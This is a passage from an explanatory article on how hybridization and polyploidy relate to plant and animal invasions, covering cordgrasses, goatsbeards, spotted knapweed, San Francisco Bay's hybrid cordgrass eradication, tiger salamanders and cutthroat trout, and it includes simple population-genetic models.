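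These mechanisms may explain how common cordgrass survives in saltmarshes, but not why it spread further than its parents. Smooth cordgrass has the same retrotransposon beside its copy of the gene, so common cordgrass probably inherited it. Payet and colleagues compared gene families with those of banana, maize and three other grasses rather than those of the parents, so some of the expansions may be older than the cross. A plant that contains two species' genomes will also have more copies of many genes.

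### Why the French hybrid did not become an invader

The same two parent species also crossed in south-west France, where botanists found *S. × neyrautii* in 1892. It has no known fertile descendant and has not become invasive, which suggests that crossing the two species was not enough and that the English hybrid's success depended on chromosome doubling. The French hybrid was not necessarily a worse plant, since doubling is a rare accident that may never have happened there, and nobody shipped thousands of its fragments around the world. The two hybrids also differed in the activity of about a quarter of the gene groups that Giraud and colleagues studied.

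The case that hybridization caused the invasion is stronger for common cordgrass than for the Africanized bee, because common cordgrass would not exist without the cross. In Britain, smooth cordgrass rarely sets seed and has remained at one site, while small cordgrass has declined. But smooth cordgrass can be highly invasive elsewhere without hybridizing with small cordgrass. People introduced it to China in the late 1970s, and by 2023 it covered 68,000 hectares there, nearly twice the area common cordgrass had reached in 1980.

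## Goatsbeards, and whether polyploid plants are more likely to invade

Common cordgrass is one of the few polyploid species that seem to have originated only once, according to *On the road to diploidization?*, so it is hard to tell how much of its success was luck. Two goatsbeards in the north-western United States are more informative, because the same crosses have produced them repeatedly.

Goatsbeards are relatives of the dandelion and usually live for two years. In the early 1900s, people brought three European species, *Tragopogon dubius*, *T. pratensis* and *T. porrifolius*, to the Palouse, a region of eastern Washington and neighbouring Idaho. All three are diploid, with two sets of chromosomes, 12 in total. In 1950 the botanist Marion Ownbey described two new species from the Palouse, each with 24 chromosomes. *T. miscellus* came from crosses between *T. dubius* and *T. pratensis*,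 and *T. mirus* from crosses between *T. dubius* and *T. porrifolius*.

Like common cordgrass, the goatsbeards *Tragopogon mirus* and *T. miscellus* are fertile allopolyploids that can preserve hybrid vigor. Te Beest, Le Roux and colleagues report in *The more the better?* (2011) that *T. mirus* carried a different version from each parent at 33% of the genes tested, and *T. miscellus* at 43%.

### Many separate origins

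Genetic markers revealed different combinations of parental gene versions in different populations of the same species, which suggests that each species arose more than once. A single origin should have left all the populations with much the same combination. *Transcriptome Dynamics of the Inflorescence in Reciprocally Formed Allopolyploid Tragopogon miscellus (Asteraceae)* gives at least 21 origins for *T. miscellus* and at least 11 for *T. mirus*, all within about 50 generations. The true numbers could be higher, because two origins from genetically identical parents would look like one.

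The flowers of *T. miscellus* show that the cross has succeeded in both directions. Plants descended from a *T. dubius* mother have long petal-like florets and open flower heads, while those descended from a *T. pratensis* mother have short florets and closed heads.

Polyploids often arise more than once. In Scotland, a new monkeyflower, *Mimulus peregrinus*, arose at least once on the mainland and once on Orkney. *Speciation by genome duplication* reports that each population closely resembles the sterile hybrids growing nearby.

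Each of the two goatsbeards arose many times, so neither exists because of a single unlikely event. But biologists can count only the origins that left descendants, and nobody knows how many other plants with doubled chromosomes appeared in the Palouse and died out.

### Which genetic changes recur

Each origin repeats the same natural experiment, so biologists can check whether the new genomes change in the same ways. Many genes in *T. miscellus* have lost one parent's copy. *Homeolog loss and expression changes in natural populations* summarizes studies in which 27 of 46 parental gene copies were missing from some plants and 9 of 34 were silent. Which copies were missing or silent varied from plant to plant, but populations of separate origin showed similar overall patterns, with copies from *T. dubius* slightly more likely to disappear. First-generation hybrids had none of these changes,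 so hybridization alone did not immediately cause them.

Some plants have also gained and lost whole chromosomes. They still have the expected 24, but not 12 from each parent species. They lack one or two from one parent and have extra copies of the other parent's instead, as *Review of the Application of Modern Cytogenetic Methods (FISH/GISH)* describes. This could happen when matching chromosomes from the two parent species pair with each other, which they rarely do in common cordgrass. These changes give selection more variation to act on, although most new genetic changes in polyploids are harmful, according to *Rapid Chromosome Evolution in Recently Formed Polyploids in Tragopogon (Asteraceae)*.

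Researchers have also remade *T. mirus* to see whether its genome changes in a repeatable way. In Pullman, Washington, *T. dubius* has nearly twice as many copies of the ribosomal genes as *T. porrifolius*, so about two-thirds of the copies in *T. mirus* should come from *T. dubius*. Only 20% to 25% do in the wild plants. *Similar patterns of rDNA evolution in synthetic and recently formed natural populations* reports that one of three artificial lines from Pullman parents closely resembled the wild plants. The other two had smaller imbalances, and some plants in one of them had more copies from *T. dubius* than from *T. porrifolius*. Researchers can therefore somewhat predict the direction of change, but not the outcome in any one line.

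### Success in the Palouse

Ellstrand and Schierenbeck included both new goatsbeards among their 28 invasive hybrids, citing a "substantial increase in range and numbers" by 1991. In some places the hybrids have continued to expand alongside the parent species. *T. pratensis* has become scarce in the Palouse, but that doesn't establish that *T. miscellus* displaced it.

The plants may also spread less well than their increase in range suggests. If nearly every population originated separately, as the cytogenetic review concludes, many new populations came from the parents crossing at that site rather than from seed from an older population. The new species also grow in much the same habitats as their parents, whereas common cordgrass moved onto mud where few other plants could grow.

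This overlap may help explain why neither new goatsbeard has become a major invader elsewhere, since the parent species can already occupy much of the suitable ground. The new species are also young, and people have had no reason to ship them abroad as they shipped cordgrass. In Europe, the two allopolyploids never formed because their parent species were geographically separated, according to *Trajectories of Homoeolog-Specific Expression in Allotetraploid Tragopogon castellanus Populations of Independent Origins*.

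But time alone may not make them invasive. *T. castellanus*, an allopolyploid goatsbeard that also arose more than once, is about 2.6 million years old and still grows only in the northern half of the Iberian Peninsula. Hybridization followed by chromosome doubling can reliably produce a new species, but that species may not spread far.

### Why extra chromosome sets might help

Many invasive plants are polyploid, and biologists have proposed several reasons why extra chromosome sets might help them. Some of these reasons apply to autopolyploids, whose sets all come from one species, as well as to allopolyploids.

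The first benefit is protection from harmful recessive mutations. If a faulty version makes up 10% of the copies of a gene in a randomly mating population, about 1% of diploids will have two faulty copies (0.1²). Among autopolyploids with four chromosome sets (tetraploids), only 0.01% will have four faulty copies (0.1⁴). But selection then removes the faulty version more slowly, and new mutations make it more common. In the simplest model, its frequency rises to about 32%. By then, 1% of tetraploids have four faulty copies and the advantage is gone. The benefit is therefore greatest soon after doubling, when a new lineage is becoming established.

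Spare gene copies may help over a longer period, because one copy can keep its original function while another changes and perhaps acquires a new one. Many polyploids also fertilize themselves more often than diploids do, or form seed without fertilization, so a single plant can start a colony.

Stress tolerance is a less consistent benefit. Polyploids usually have larger cells and fewer, larger leaf pores, which can reduce water loss. Several polyploids tolerate drought better than their diploid relatives, but te Beest and colleagues found that cold tolerance rises with ploidy (the number of chromosome sets) in some species and falls in others. They also cite several comparisons in which polyploids were no better than diploids at adjusting their growth to different conditions.

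Old polyploids may owe their advantages to evolution since their chromosomes doubled. The biologist Justin Ramsey tested this with a wild yarrow that includes tetraploids, which have four chromosome sets, and hexaploids, which have six. On sand dunes, established hexaploids had five times the fitness of tetraploids. New hexaploids, the first generation to carry the extra sets, had 70% of that advantage, so most of the benefit in this case came from the extra sets themselves.

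### The costs of extra sets

The first problem for a new polyploid is a shortage of compatible mates. If 1% of the plants in a field are tetraploid, the rest are diploid, and pollen travels at random, 99% of a tetraploid's seeds will have a diploid father. These seeds grow into plants with three sets of chromosomes, which are usually sterile. A diploid loses only 1% of its seeds this way, so each tetraploid must produce 99 times as many seeds as a diploid for tetraploids to hold their share of the population. In general, if tetraploids make up a fraction *p* of the population, each must produce (1 − *p*)/*p* times as many seeds as a diploid.

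Self-fertilization largely solves the problem. A tetraploid that produces half its seeds by self-fertilization would need only about twice a diploid's output at the same 1% frequency. Te Beest and colleagues point out that transport can remove the problem altogether, because a polyploid that arrives without its diploid relatives no longer receives their pollen. Introduction to a new region may therefore help polyploids more than diploids, even if both are equally well adapted to it.

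Extra chromosome sets can also disrupt egg and pollen formation. Several matching chromosomes may pair at once and then separate unevenly, which lowers fertility, although selection can restore it quickly. Larger genomes also take longer to copy and need more nitrogen and phosphorus, which can slow growth.

### What the comparisons show

In *Ploidy influences rarity and invasiveness in plants*, Pandit, Pocock and Kunin (2011) compared 81 invasive species with 2,356 others from the same genera. After accounting for relatedness, they found that polyploids were 20% more likely than diploids to be invasive. They also compared 640 endangered species with 9,005 relatives and found that polyploids were 14% less likely to be endangered.

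The effect on invasiveness is modest in absolute terms, because only about 3% of the species in the first comparison were invasive. If 3% of diploids are invasive, a 20% increase would mean that 3.6% of polyploids are. The researchers found no significant effect when they instead measured ploidy by each species' chromosome number relative to the lowest in its genus.

te Beest and colleagues looked up 128 of the world's most widespread invasive plants and classed 55% as polyploid. Whether that is high depends on the comparison. Among the 7,285 species of known ploidy in a later global dataset, 30% were polyploid, but an estimate based on the size of leaf pores puts the share among all living flowering plants at about 70%. The second figure includes ancient doublings, which would also raise the invaders' share to about two-thirds. On that reckoning, invasive plants are no more often polyploid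 than other flowering plants.

The 128 invaders were more distinctive in how much they varied within species. About 44% had populations with different numbers of chromosome sets, compared with about 13% of species in California's flora. Such variation might help a species occupy different environments. But botanists also study major invaders closely, which makes rare forms more likely to be found. In 16 of the 55 variable species, one form dominated and the others were typically known from a single record.

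Pyšek, Lučanová and colleagues assembled a global dataset of genome sizes for 11,049 species (*Small genome size and variation in ploidy levels support the naturalization*, 2023). They separated two stages of invasion, calling a species naturalized once it formed self-sustaining populations outside its native range and invasive if it also harmed the environment there. Polyploids were more likely than diploids to have naturalized somewhere, and species with both diploid and polyploid forms were the most likely. The number of ploidy levels in a species explained about 5% of the variation in whether it had naturalized.

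Pyšek and colleagues found stronger evidence that polyploidy helps plants become established than that it helps established plants spread. Naturalized species with more ploidy levels occurred in slightly fewer regions, and a species' ploidy level had no significant effect on how many regions it had invaded. However, when they limited the analysis to species with two, four or six sets of chromosomes and accounted for the amount of DNA in each set, species with higher ploidy had invaded more regions.

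A recent study of North America gives more support to the idea that polyploids are more likely to invade. In *Links of ploidy with other traits and distributions of nonnative species* (2026), Guo, Qian and Qian examined 1,804 non-native plants and found that those with higher ploidy had larger ranges. But 54% of these plants were polyploid, almost the same share as among te Beest and colleagues' worst invaders. Although the two studies may have classified polyploids differently, the similarity gives little reason to think that the worst invaders are more often polyploid than other introduced plants.

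### Hybridity, genome size, life form and planting

These surveys provide little evidence about hybridization because they count autopolyploids and allopolyploids together. Canada goldenrod is an autopolyploid, and in *Cytogeography of Naturalized Solidago canadensis Populations in Europe* (2023), Tian, Cheng and colleagues attribute its successful invasion of East Asia to chromosome doubling within the species. *Autopolyploidy-driven range expansion of a temperate-originated plant to pan-tropic under global change* examined 2,062 goldenrod samples from 471 places and found more chromosome sets in plants from warmer places and lower latitudes. Polyploidy can therefore accompany an invasion without a cross between species. Conversely, weedy beets and California wild radish are hybrids whose success didn't depend on chromosome doubling.

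Genome size complicates the comparison, because polyploidy adds DNA while small genomes seem to favour invasion. Plants with less DNA can divide their cells faster and often have smaller seeds and shorter generations. In *The contrasting effects of genome size, chromosome number and ploidy level*, Pandit, White and Pocock (2014) analysed 890 species from 62 genera that contained both invasive and non-invasive plants. Invasiveness rose with chromosome number and fell with genome size, even though species with more chromosomes tended to have larger genomes.

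Genome size and chromosome number each explained less than 4% of the variation in invasiveness, and together they explained 9%. Results were similar when the researchers used ploidy instead of chromosome number. A plant with many small chromosome sets may get some of the benefits of polyploidy without all the disadvantages of a large genome. The pattern doesn't hold in every family, though. Lopes, Mota and colleagues measured genome size in 256 kinds of cactus, 32 of them invasive, and found no significant difference between the invasive kinds and the rest (*Genome size variation in Cactaceae and its relationship with invasiveness*, 2021).

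Polyploidy is more common among perennial herbs than among trees, so comparing polyploids with diploids can partly mean comparing herbs with trees. *Residence time, native range size, and genome size predict naturalization among angiosperms* examined plants introduced to Australia and found only a weak, indirect effect of polyploidy. Among the naturalized species, those with several ploidy levels outnumbered those with a single level only in perennial herbs.

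Planting may be the most serious problem. Breeders often double chromosomes to improve crops and garden flowers, so people may introduce polyploids more often and grow them more widely. Kinlock, Adams and colleagues, in *Naturalization of ornamental plants in the United States depends on cultivation*, emphasize that cultivation is central to plant invasions. *Historical frequency of plants in nursery catalogues predicts likelihood of naturalization* (2025) links naturalization to how often nurseries listed a plant. A global analysis, *Plant invasion and naturalization are influenced by genome size* (2024), found that human assistance contributed substantially to naturalization and spread.

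Pandit, White and Pocock accounted for relatedness and latitude but not for planting. If gardeners prefer polyploids, these plants could naturalize more often without being better at invading. An earlier study that te Beest and colleagues cite offers some evidence against this explanation. It found that species with more ploidy levels were more likely to become invasive but no more likely to be introduced.

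### Species with diploid and polyploid forms

Comparing forms of the same species removes many of these differences. If extra chromosome sets help, polyploids should do better abroad than diploids that had the same opportunity to invade. Te Beest and colleagues compiled the number of chromosome sets found in native and introduced populations, including those below.

| Plant | Sets in native range | Sets in introduced range |
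|---|---|---|
| Spotted knapweed | 2 or 4 | 4, rarely 2 (North America) |
| Narrow-leaved ragwort | 2 or 4 | 4 (Europe) |
| Purple loosestrife | 2, 4 or 6, rarely 3 | 4 (North America) |
| Purple false brome | 2 or 4 | 4 (North America) |
| Bermuda buttercup | 2 or 4, rarely 5 | 4 or 5 (Mediterranean and other temperate regions) |
| Flowering rush | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 (North America) |

The table doesn't record which forms people shipped, so the first four plants are weaker evidence that polyploidy helps plants invade than they appear. If only tetraploids arrived, their dominance doesn't show how diploids would have done. te Beest and colleagues attribute the false brome pattern to such a founder effect, in which the first arrivals determine the make-up of the new population. They think narrow-leaved ragwort succeeded because its tetraploids came from the South African highlands and already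 tolerated cold. In that case, the climate at the source may have mattered as much as the number of chromosome sets.

Bermuda buttercups with five sets of chromosomes are very rare in the species' native South Africa but dominate many invaded regions. They spread through small bulbs, so they don't need a compatible mate. A few introduced plants could have founded much of the invasion, and they may have succeeded more because they clone themselves than because they have a fifth set.

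Spotted knapweed, a purple-flowered plant from Europe and western Asia, provides a better test. It reached North America in the late 1800s and now forms dense stands on rangeland and roadsides. Treier, Steinger, Müller-Schärer and colleagues (2009) determined the ploidy of more than 2,000 plants from 93 native and 48 invasive populations. Most plants in the native range are diploid, but nearly all of those in North America are tetraploid.

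The usual interpretation is that both diploids and tetraploids arrived, but only the tetraploids became invasive. *Biological invasions, climate change and genomics* treats this as one of the best examples of polyploidy contributing to an invasion. But there is little evidence that diploids had a fair chance to invade. Researchers have found them in only one mixed stand, in western Canada, and te Beest and colleagues acknowledge that the original seed may have come mostly from tetraploid populations. A few diploids could also have arrived later, when tetraploids were already established.

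The tetraploids do have traits that could help them invade. Diploids usually flower once and die, while tetraploids mostly live longer and set seed over several years. In Europe, the tetraploids occur in a wider range of climates, including drier ones. In *Plant origin and ploidy influence gene expression and life cycle characteristics*, Broz, Manter and colleagues (2009) grew native diploids, native tetraploids and North American tetraploids in the same greenhouse. Both ploidy and place of origin affected the plants' life cycles. North American tetraploids therefore differ from European ones in ways that ploidy can't explain, either because they evolved after arrival or because they came from an unusual source.

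The strongest evidence comes from Europe, where both forms were certainly present, so selective shipment to another continent can't explain the tetraploids' expansion. *Herbarium specimens reveal a cryptic invasion of polyploid Centaurea stoebe in Europe* (2024) used dated museum specimens to reconstruct where each form had grown. The tetraploids had expanded into the diploids' range, particularly along roadsides and in heavily paved or built-up places, and the study attributes this largely to their better ability to colonize new ground. The invasion had gone unnoticed because botanists already considered the species native.

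Even so, it doesn't isolate the effect of chromosome doubling. The tetraploids are an established lineage with its own evolutionary history, and their longer lives could have evolved after the doubling. A closer test would be to double the chromosomes of present-day diploids and sow the new tetraploids along roads beside both existing forms. Knapweeds can also invade without extra chromosome sets. Yellow starthistle, a widespread invader from the same genus, shows no traces of polyploidization in either its native or introduced populations.

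## Cordgrass in San Francisco Bay and the genetic swamping of native species

Hybrids can also invade without extra chromosome sets if their parents are similar enough to have fertile offspring. This happened in San Francisco Bay with smooth cordgrass, the American parent of common cordgrass. Its hybrid in England was sterile until the chromosomes doubled, but in California smooth cordgrass crossed with a different species, a native cordgrass, and the offspring were fertile. They bred with one another and with both parent species to form a hybrid swarm.

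The native species is Pacific cordgrass (*Spartina foliosa*), which grows in a narrow band along the lower edge of the marsh. Rohmer and Kerr (2025), in *2023-2024 Monitoring and Treatment Report*, trace the introduced cordgrass to seed collected in Maryland in the early 1970s for an experiment in restoring marsh and stabilizing dredged mud. The two species are closely related, and both have 62 chromosomes, according to Fortune, Schierenbeck and colleagues (2008), in *The enigmatic invasive Spartina densiflora*.

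Another cross in the Bay shows how much a hybrid's spread depends on its fertility. In 1972 people planted Chilean cordgrass (*Spartina densiflora*), which has 70 chromosomes, in a park on the Bay's northern shore. It also crossed with the native cordgrass, but Strong and Ayres (2013), in *Ecological and Evolutionary Misadventures of Spartina*, report that the hybrids mostly had 66 or 67 chromosomes and made no seed. By 2009, biologists had found these hybrids in 23 of the 32 marshes where the parents grew together, so the two species crossed easily. But only the fertile hybrids of smooth cordgrass spread widely over the Bay's open mud. Common cordgrass, planted in the same park in 1972, never spread beyond it.

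### From a few crosses to a swarm

The first crosses were probably few, because smooth cordgrass grew in only a few places. But cordgrasses are wind-pollinated, and Anttila, Daehler and colleagues (1998), in *Greater male fitness of a rare invader*, found that smooth cordgrass produced 21 times as much viable pollen as the native. On native flowers, 28% of smooth cordgrass pollen grains germinated, about one and a half times the rate for native pollen. With added smooth cordgrass pollen, native plants set almost eight times as much seed as they did with native pollen.

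The reverse cross seemed to fail, since native pollen did not increase seed set in smooth cordgrass. Chloroplast DNA, which cordgrasses inherit from the mother, later showed that some hybrids descended from native mothers and others from smooth cordgrass mothers. The two species therefore crossed in both directions, though probably far more often with the native as the mother.

Once hybrids flowered, the wind carried their pollen too, so a native plant near a hybrid could produce backcross seed even if no smooth cordgrass grew nearby. Hybrids also pollinated one another. *Sexual reproduction of cordgrass hybrids (Spartina foliosa x alterniflora) invading tidal marshes* (Ayres, Zaremba and colleagues, 2007) reports DNA tests of cordgrass plants over several years and concludes that hybrids, rather than either parent species, were the main colonizers of new ground.

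Some hybrids could also fertilize themselves. Both parent species in the Bay are largely unable to do so, and a shortage of pollen limits how much seed they set. This is a serious handicap for a plant whose seed drifts on the tide and may take root on bare mud far from any neighbour. Self-fertilized seed set in the hybrids averaged 13% and ranged from zero to 76%. Plants that had recently colonized open mud were more self-fertile than their ancestors in a nearby cordgrass meadow.

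Selection could have produced this difference within about 30 years, because an isolated self-fertile plant can seed the mud around it and pass self-fertility on to many of its offspring. Sloop, Ayres and Strong, in *Self-fertility in invasive cordgrass hybrids (Spartina alterniflora x S. foliosa)*, concluded that self-fertility overcame the pollen shortage and sped up the invasion. Willapa Bay, Washington, is a rough comparison. Smooth cordgrass invaded there without hybridizing, and a lack of pollen slowed its spread where plants were sparse.

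### Did the hybrids outdo both parents?

The hybrids are reputed to be larger and hardier than either parent. Estuary News describes them as taller and denser than the other invasive cordgrasses, and able to grow anywhere from mostly submerged mud to mostly dry marsh. Rohmer and Kerr report that they make more seed than the native cordgrass and can establish lower on the shore.

Experimental evidence for greater size is weaker. Hovick and Whitney (2014), in *Hybridisation is associated with increased fecundity and size in invasive taxa*, looked for experiments that compared invasive hybrids with their more invasive parent. They found one for these cordgrasses, a greenhouse test by Ayres and colleagues (2004). The hybrids were larger than the native but no larger than smooth cordgrass. Much of their advantage over the native could therefore have been inherited from smooth cordgrass.

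Despite the greenhouse result, transgressive segregation could still have produced a few exceptional hybrids that founded most of the new colonies. In *Invasive hybrid cordgrass (Spartina alterniflora x S. foliosa) recruitment dynamics*, Sloop, Ayres and Strong (2004) predicted that such a group was driving the invasion. They noted that the hybrids were spreading faster than exponentially, meaning that the growth rate itself was rising. This would be expected if better hybrids were replacing poorer ones, but it could also happen if the pollen shortage eased as plants grew closer together.

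Self-fertility is the best evidence that the cross added something new, because neither parent showed it in the Bay. But smooth cordgrass might have invaded the Bay without hybridizing, as it did in Willapa Bay and China. The cross probably sped up the invasion, and it brought the native species' genes into the invading population.

### Eradication and the endangered rail

In 2000 California's coastal agency and the US Fish and Wildlife Service set up the Invasive Spartina Project to remove the introduced cordgrasses. The infestation peaked at 326 hectares in 2005, the year treatment began throughout the Bay. By 2024 it was down to 7.7 hectares, nearly all of it hybrids of smooth cordgrass. These figures exclude the gaps between stems, and the area crews must treat is usually five to ten times larger. Rohmer and Kerr put the project's funding since 2000 at $58.8 million.

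Crews spray most of the hybrids with herbicide, but first they have to find them. A hybrid that comes from repeated backcrossing can look like the native for several growing seasons, so biologists send plants they are unsure about for genetic testing. At one restored marsh in 2024, tests identified five hybrids that the crew had left untreated. By the time the results came, most of the plants were dying back for the winter and no longer carried herbicide down to their roots.

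*Spartina eradication is now a zombie project*, a post on the Million Trees blog by an opponent of the eradication, reports 500 genetic tests a year and cites the hybrids' resemblance to the native cordgrass as one reason to stop. The resemblance does make the work slow and expensive. But hybrids that look like the native can still pollinate it, and what happened when treatment stopped suggests that the remaining plants would multiply.

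In 2011 and 2012, the US Fish and Wildlife Service restricted treatment at 11 sites to protect the California Ridgway's rail, an endangered marsh bird that nests in the tall hybrids and shelters there at high tide. At one of the sites, Fan Marsh, the hybrids returned to their original extent during a 12-year pause in treatment and covered all the available tidal marsh. By 2022, the six areas still under restriction held 87% of the Bay's invasive cordgrass. Seed from these areas also spread to their surroundings, and a small marsh built beside one of them in autumn 2022 had hybrids by the following year.

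Lampert, Hastings and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal approaches for balancing invasive species eradication and endangered species management*, modelled the conflict between removing the hybrids and protecting the endangered rail. Removing the hybrids as fast as possible would be best if that were the only aim, but protecting the rail as well would require managers to work more slowly and restore native cordgrass as they went.

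The actual programme has moved in this direction. The wildlife service allowed full treatment to resume at some sites in 2018 and approved a schedule for the rest in 2023. Crews now plant native marsh vegetation and build small islands where rails can take refuge at high tide. In San Leandro Bay, however, they are waiting to plant native cordgrass until hybrids are scarce enough that the new plants won't cross with them.

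Rail numbers have risen during this work. The Invasive Spartina Project's *Summer 2025 Update* (2025) reports 1,137 birds, up 23% from 2022, with a 25% increase at sites where treatment had never stopped. The project's *Spring 2026 Update* (2026) gives a high count of 715 birds across more than 100 areas where surveyors had found 633 the year before. Rails can evidently recover while crews remove the hybrids, although some of the increase probably comes from planting and newly restored marshes.

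The infestation covered about 7.3 hectares in 2025, nearly 98% below its peak, according to Golden Gate Bird Alliance's *The Invasive Spartina Project and Rails*. That autumn, crews treated North Marsh, the largest remaining stand, for the first time since 2010. But the Invasive Spartina Project's *Fall 2025 Update* (2025) also describes new patches in several places, including a former salt pond recently reopened to the tide. Treatment was continuing in August 2026, according to the project's schedule (Invasive Spartina Project, 2026), and the project plans to start on Arrowhead Marsh, one of the last restricted sites, in 2027.

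### Two routes to genetic swamping

Genetic swamping is the loss of a distinct native population through interbreeding with a more numerous or fitter one. It can happen even if hybrids have no advantage. Suppose natives make up 90% of a population and invaders 10%, all mate at random, and hybrids survive and reproduce as well as the others. The chance that both parents of an offspring are purebred natives is 0.9², or 81%. If each generation replaces the last, the purebred share falls from 81% in the first generation to 66%, 43%, 19% and then 3% in the fifth.

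Native genes still make up 90% of the gene pool, but random mating has spread the invaders' 10% across nearly every individual. Purebred natives have therefore almost vanished, even though the average ancestry has not changed. Native genes will become rarer only if invaders keep arriving or selection favours the introduced genes.

The other route is for hybrids or their descendants to leave more offspring than natives do, which lets them take over from a small start with no further arrivals. Because hybrids can become abundant by either route, Hovick and Whitney point out that biologists can't infer from abundance alone that hybrids are fitter.

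Pollen output complicates the count, because a rare plant that sheds a lot of pollen can father as many seeds as a common one. If natives make up a fraction *p* of the plants, and each invader sheds *k* times as much viable pollen as a native, the share of native seed with a native father is

*p* / (*p* + *k*(1 − *p*)).

The table compares equal pollen output (*k* = 1) with the 21-fold difference that Anttila and colleagues measured. It assumes that the wind mixes all the pollen thoroughly and that every grain has the same chance of success.

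| Native share of plants | Purebred share of native seed, equal pollen | Purebred share of native seed, 21-fold difference |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 82.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.5% |

With equal pollen, a rare native still produces one purebred seed in ten. With the 21-fold difference, it produces about one in 200, and even when natives make up 90% of the plants, most of their seed is hybrid. In a real marsh, much of the pollen lands close to its source, so distant native stands are safer than the table suggests. Cordgrass is also long-lived and spreads by its roots, which slows the replacement of established plants.

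Both routes probably operated in San Francisco Bay. Heavy pollen output gave the invader a large genetic influence even though it was rare, and self-fertility and tolerance of low mud then helped some of its descendants spread. The native disappeared from some of the worst-affected places, including a flood-control channel in Alameda County. But Rohmer and Kerr estimate that more than 99% of the cordgrass in the Bay's surviving older marshes is still native, and they attribute this to control starting early enough.

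### A few fast genes in tiger salamanders

A few introduced genes have spread much farther than the rest among California's tiger salamanders. In the mid-20th century, bait dealers brought barred tiger salamanders from Texas to the Salinas Valley, where the salamanders interbred with the threatened California tiger salamander.

Fitzpatrick, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *Rapid spread of invasive genes into a threatened native species*, tested salamanders for 68 genetic markers that distinguish the native species from the introduced one. The introduced versions of 65 markers had barely spread beyond the region where people had released the introduced salamanders. The other three had spread about 90 km in 60 years and largely replaced the native versions along the way.

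The researchers' simulations rarely produced such a gap by chance. Unrecorded releases are also a poor explanation, because a transported salamander carries all its genes, not just three. The most likely cause is selection in favour of those three stretches of DNA, although the markers may only be near the genes being selected. By marker count, about 4% of the DNA of salamanders in the distant ponds is introduced (3 of 68 markers), and the rest of their native genome is largely intact, so they are not hybrids in the same sense as the cordgrass.

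The overall fitness of the hybrids is less clear. *Hybrid vigor between native and introduced salamanders raises new challenges for conservation* (Fitzpatrick and Shaffer, 2007) found that in ponds where the two species had been mixing for 50 to 60 years, larvae of mixed ancestry survived better than larvae with mostly native or mostly introduced genes. But Hovick and Whitney summarize two later experiments with different results. One found no difference in survival between hybrids and either parent. In the other, F1 and F2 hybrids survived better than the native but worse than the introduced parent, and hybrids taken from the wild survived worst. Hybrids grew larger than the native in both experiments.

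These results may be compatible with the rapid spread of three markers, because a useful gene can spread through backcrossing even if the average hybrid does no better than the native species.

### Cutthroat trout and unfit hybrids

Hybridization can also spread even when most hybrids do badly. For more than a century, people stocked rainbow trout for anglers in rivers in western North America, including those that held the native westslope cutthroat trout. The two species produce fertile hybrids.

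Muhlfeld, Kalinowski and colleagues (2009), in *Hybridization rapidly reduces fitness of a native trout in the wild*, used DNA to match young fish in a Montana stream with their parents. Fish with 20% rainbow trout ancestry had about half as many offspring as pure cutthroat trout. But first-generation hybrids and a few males with a great deal of rainbow ancestry reproduced relatively well, which helps explain how the mixing continued.

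Migration explains more of it. In *Dispersal and selection mediate hybridization between a native and invasive species*, Kovach, Muhlfeld and colleagues (2015) followed two cutthroat populations from 1984 to 2007. Rainbow ancestry rose quickly in both despite strong selection against it, because fish with a lot of rainbow ancestry kept arriving from other populations faster than selection could remove their genes. Hybrids had some apparent advantages, including larger size at spawning, but were still at a disadvantage overall.

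A simple model shows how migration can outweigh selection. Suppose selection cuts the contribution of a rainbow gene by a fraction *s* relative to a cutthroat gene in each generation, and immigrants carrying only rainbow genes then supply a fraction *m* of the gene pool. If *m* is smaller than *s*, the rainbow share settles at *m*/*s*. Kovach and colleagues estimated the average selection against fish with rainbow genes at 0.60. With that value for *s*, immigration of 6% would hold the rainbow share at 10%, and immigration of 30% would hold it at half. If immigration reached 60%, the cutthroat genes would eventually disappear despite being fitter.

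The remedy therefore depends on how the foreign genes spread. In the trout model, halving immigration halves the share of rainbow trout ancestry, so removing a few heavily hybridized source populations, or blocking their way upstream, could let selection clear much of the foreign ancestry from other streams. In San Francisco Bay, blocking new arrivals of smooth cordgrass would achieve little, because the hybrids already there can reproduce and spread without it.

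## When invaders take up useful local genes

Introduced genes entered native populations in San Francisco Bay and the Montana streams, but genes can also move from natives into an invader, and some might help it spread. In adaptive introgression, a gene crosses into another population and becomes common because it improves survival or reproduction, while backcrossing and selection remove most of the other foreign DNA. Owens, Todesco and colleagues (2021), in *Standing variation rather than recent adaptive introgression probably underlies differentiation*, give the example of snowshoe hares in places with little snow, which probably got their brown winter coats from crosses with black-tailed jackrabbits.

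The hares are still snowshoe hares. A new hybrid lineage keeps much of both parents' genomes and must stay distinct from both, as common cordgrass does. Foreign DNA alone doesn't make a population a hybrid lineage. *Re-evaluating Homoploid Reticulate Evolution in Helianthus Sunflowers* found DNA from other species in every annual sunflower it tested. It still links hybridization to the origin of the three species that live in dunes, deserts and salt marshes, but it dates the crosses further back than earlier work did and traces two of the species to a single cross.

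### What chance alone would do

An invader can pick up a great deal of local DNA that does nothing for it. Currat, Ruedi and colleagues (2008), in *The Hidden Side of Invasions*, simulated an invader spreading across a grid of 10,000 patches, all occupied by a related local species. They followed only neutral genes, which have no effect on fitness. Where the two species share a patch, the rate of successful gene transfer is

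*A* = *γ* × 2*N*ᵢ*N*ₗ / (*N*ᵢ + *N*ₗ)².

Here *N*ᵢ and *N*ₗ are the numbers of invaders and locals, and *γ* runs from 0 (no interbreeding) to 1 (random mating). In each generation, *A* × *N*ₗ local genes enter the invader, and *A* × *N*ᵢ invader genes enter the local species.

If one invader arrives among 99 locals and *γ* is 0.04, the local genes that enter the invading population in one generation amount to about 8% of its own, while invader genes make up about eight in a million of the local population's. The invaders pass on the local genes with their own as they multiply, and their descendants carry those genes into the next patch, where the process repeats. If each new patch replaced 5% of the remaining invader ancestry, 60% of that ancestry would be left after 10 patches and 8% after 50.

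In some of the simulations, local genes made up as much as 95% of the invader's neutral genes when *γ* was only 0.03. Above 0.10 the replacement was almost complete, even when the invader lived at 100 times the density of the local species. The invader still won, because the model gives it a competitive advantage that doesn't depend on the neutral genes. Young invasions should absorb fewer local genes. On a grid of 400 patches over 200 generations, reaching similar levels took about four times as much interbreeding.

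Currat and colleagues then found 44 real expansions that had data on mitochondrial or chloroplast DNA and in which they could tell which species had arrived first. In 36, the DNA had moved mainly from the local species into the invader, in seven it had moved the other way, and one was mixed. This supports the predicted direction well, but such DNA is a tiny part of the genome, and the model predicts that it crosses more readily than most. A later simulation study, *The Spatial Signature of Introgression After a Biological Invasion With Hybridization*, also found that neutral local genes should become more common in the invader across the area it colonizes.

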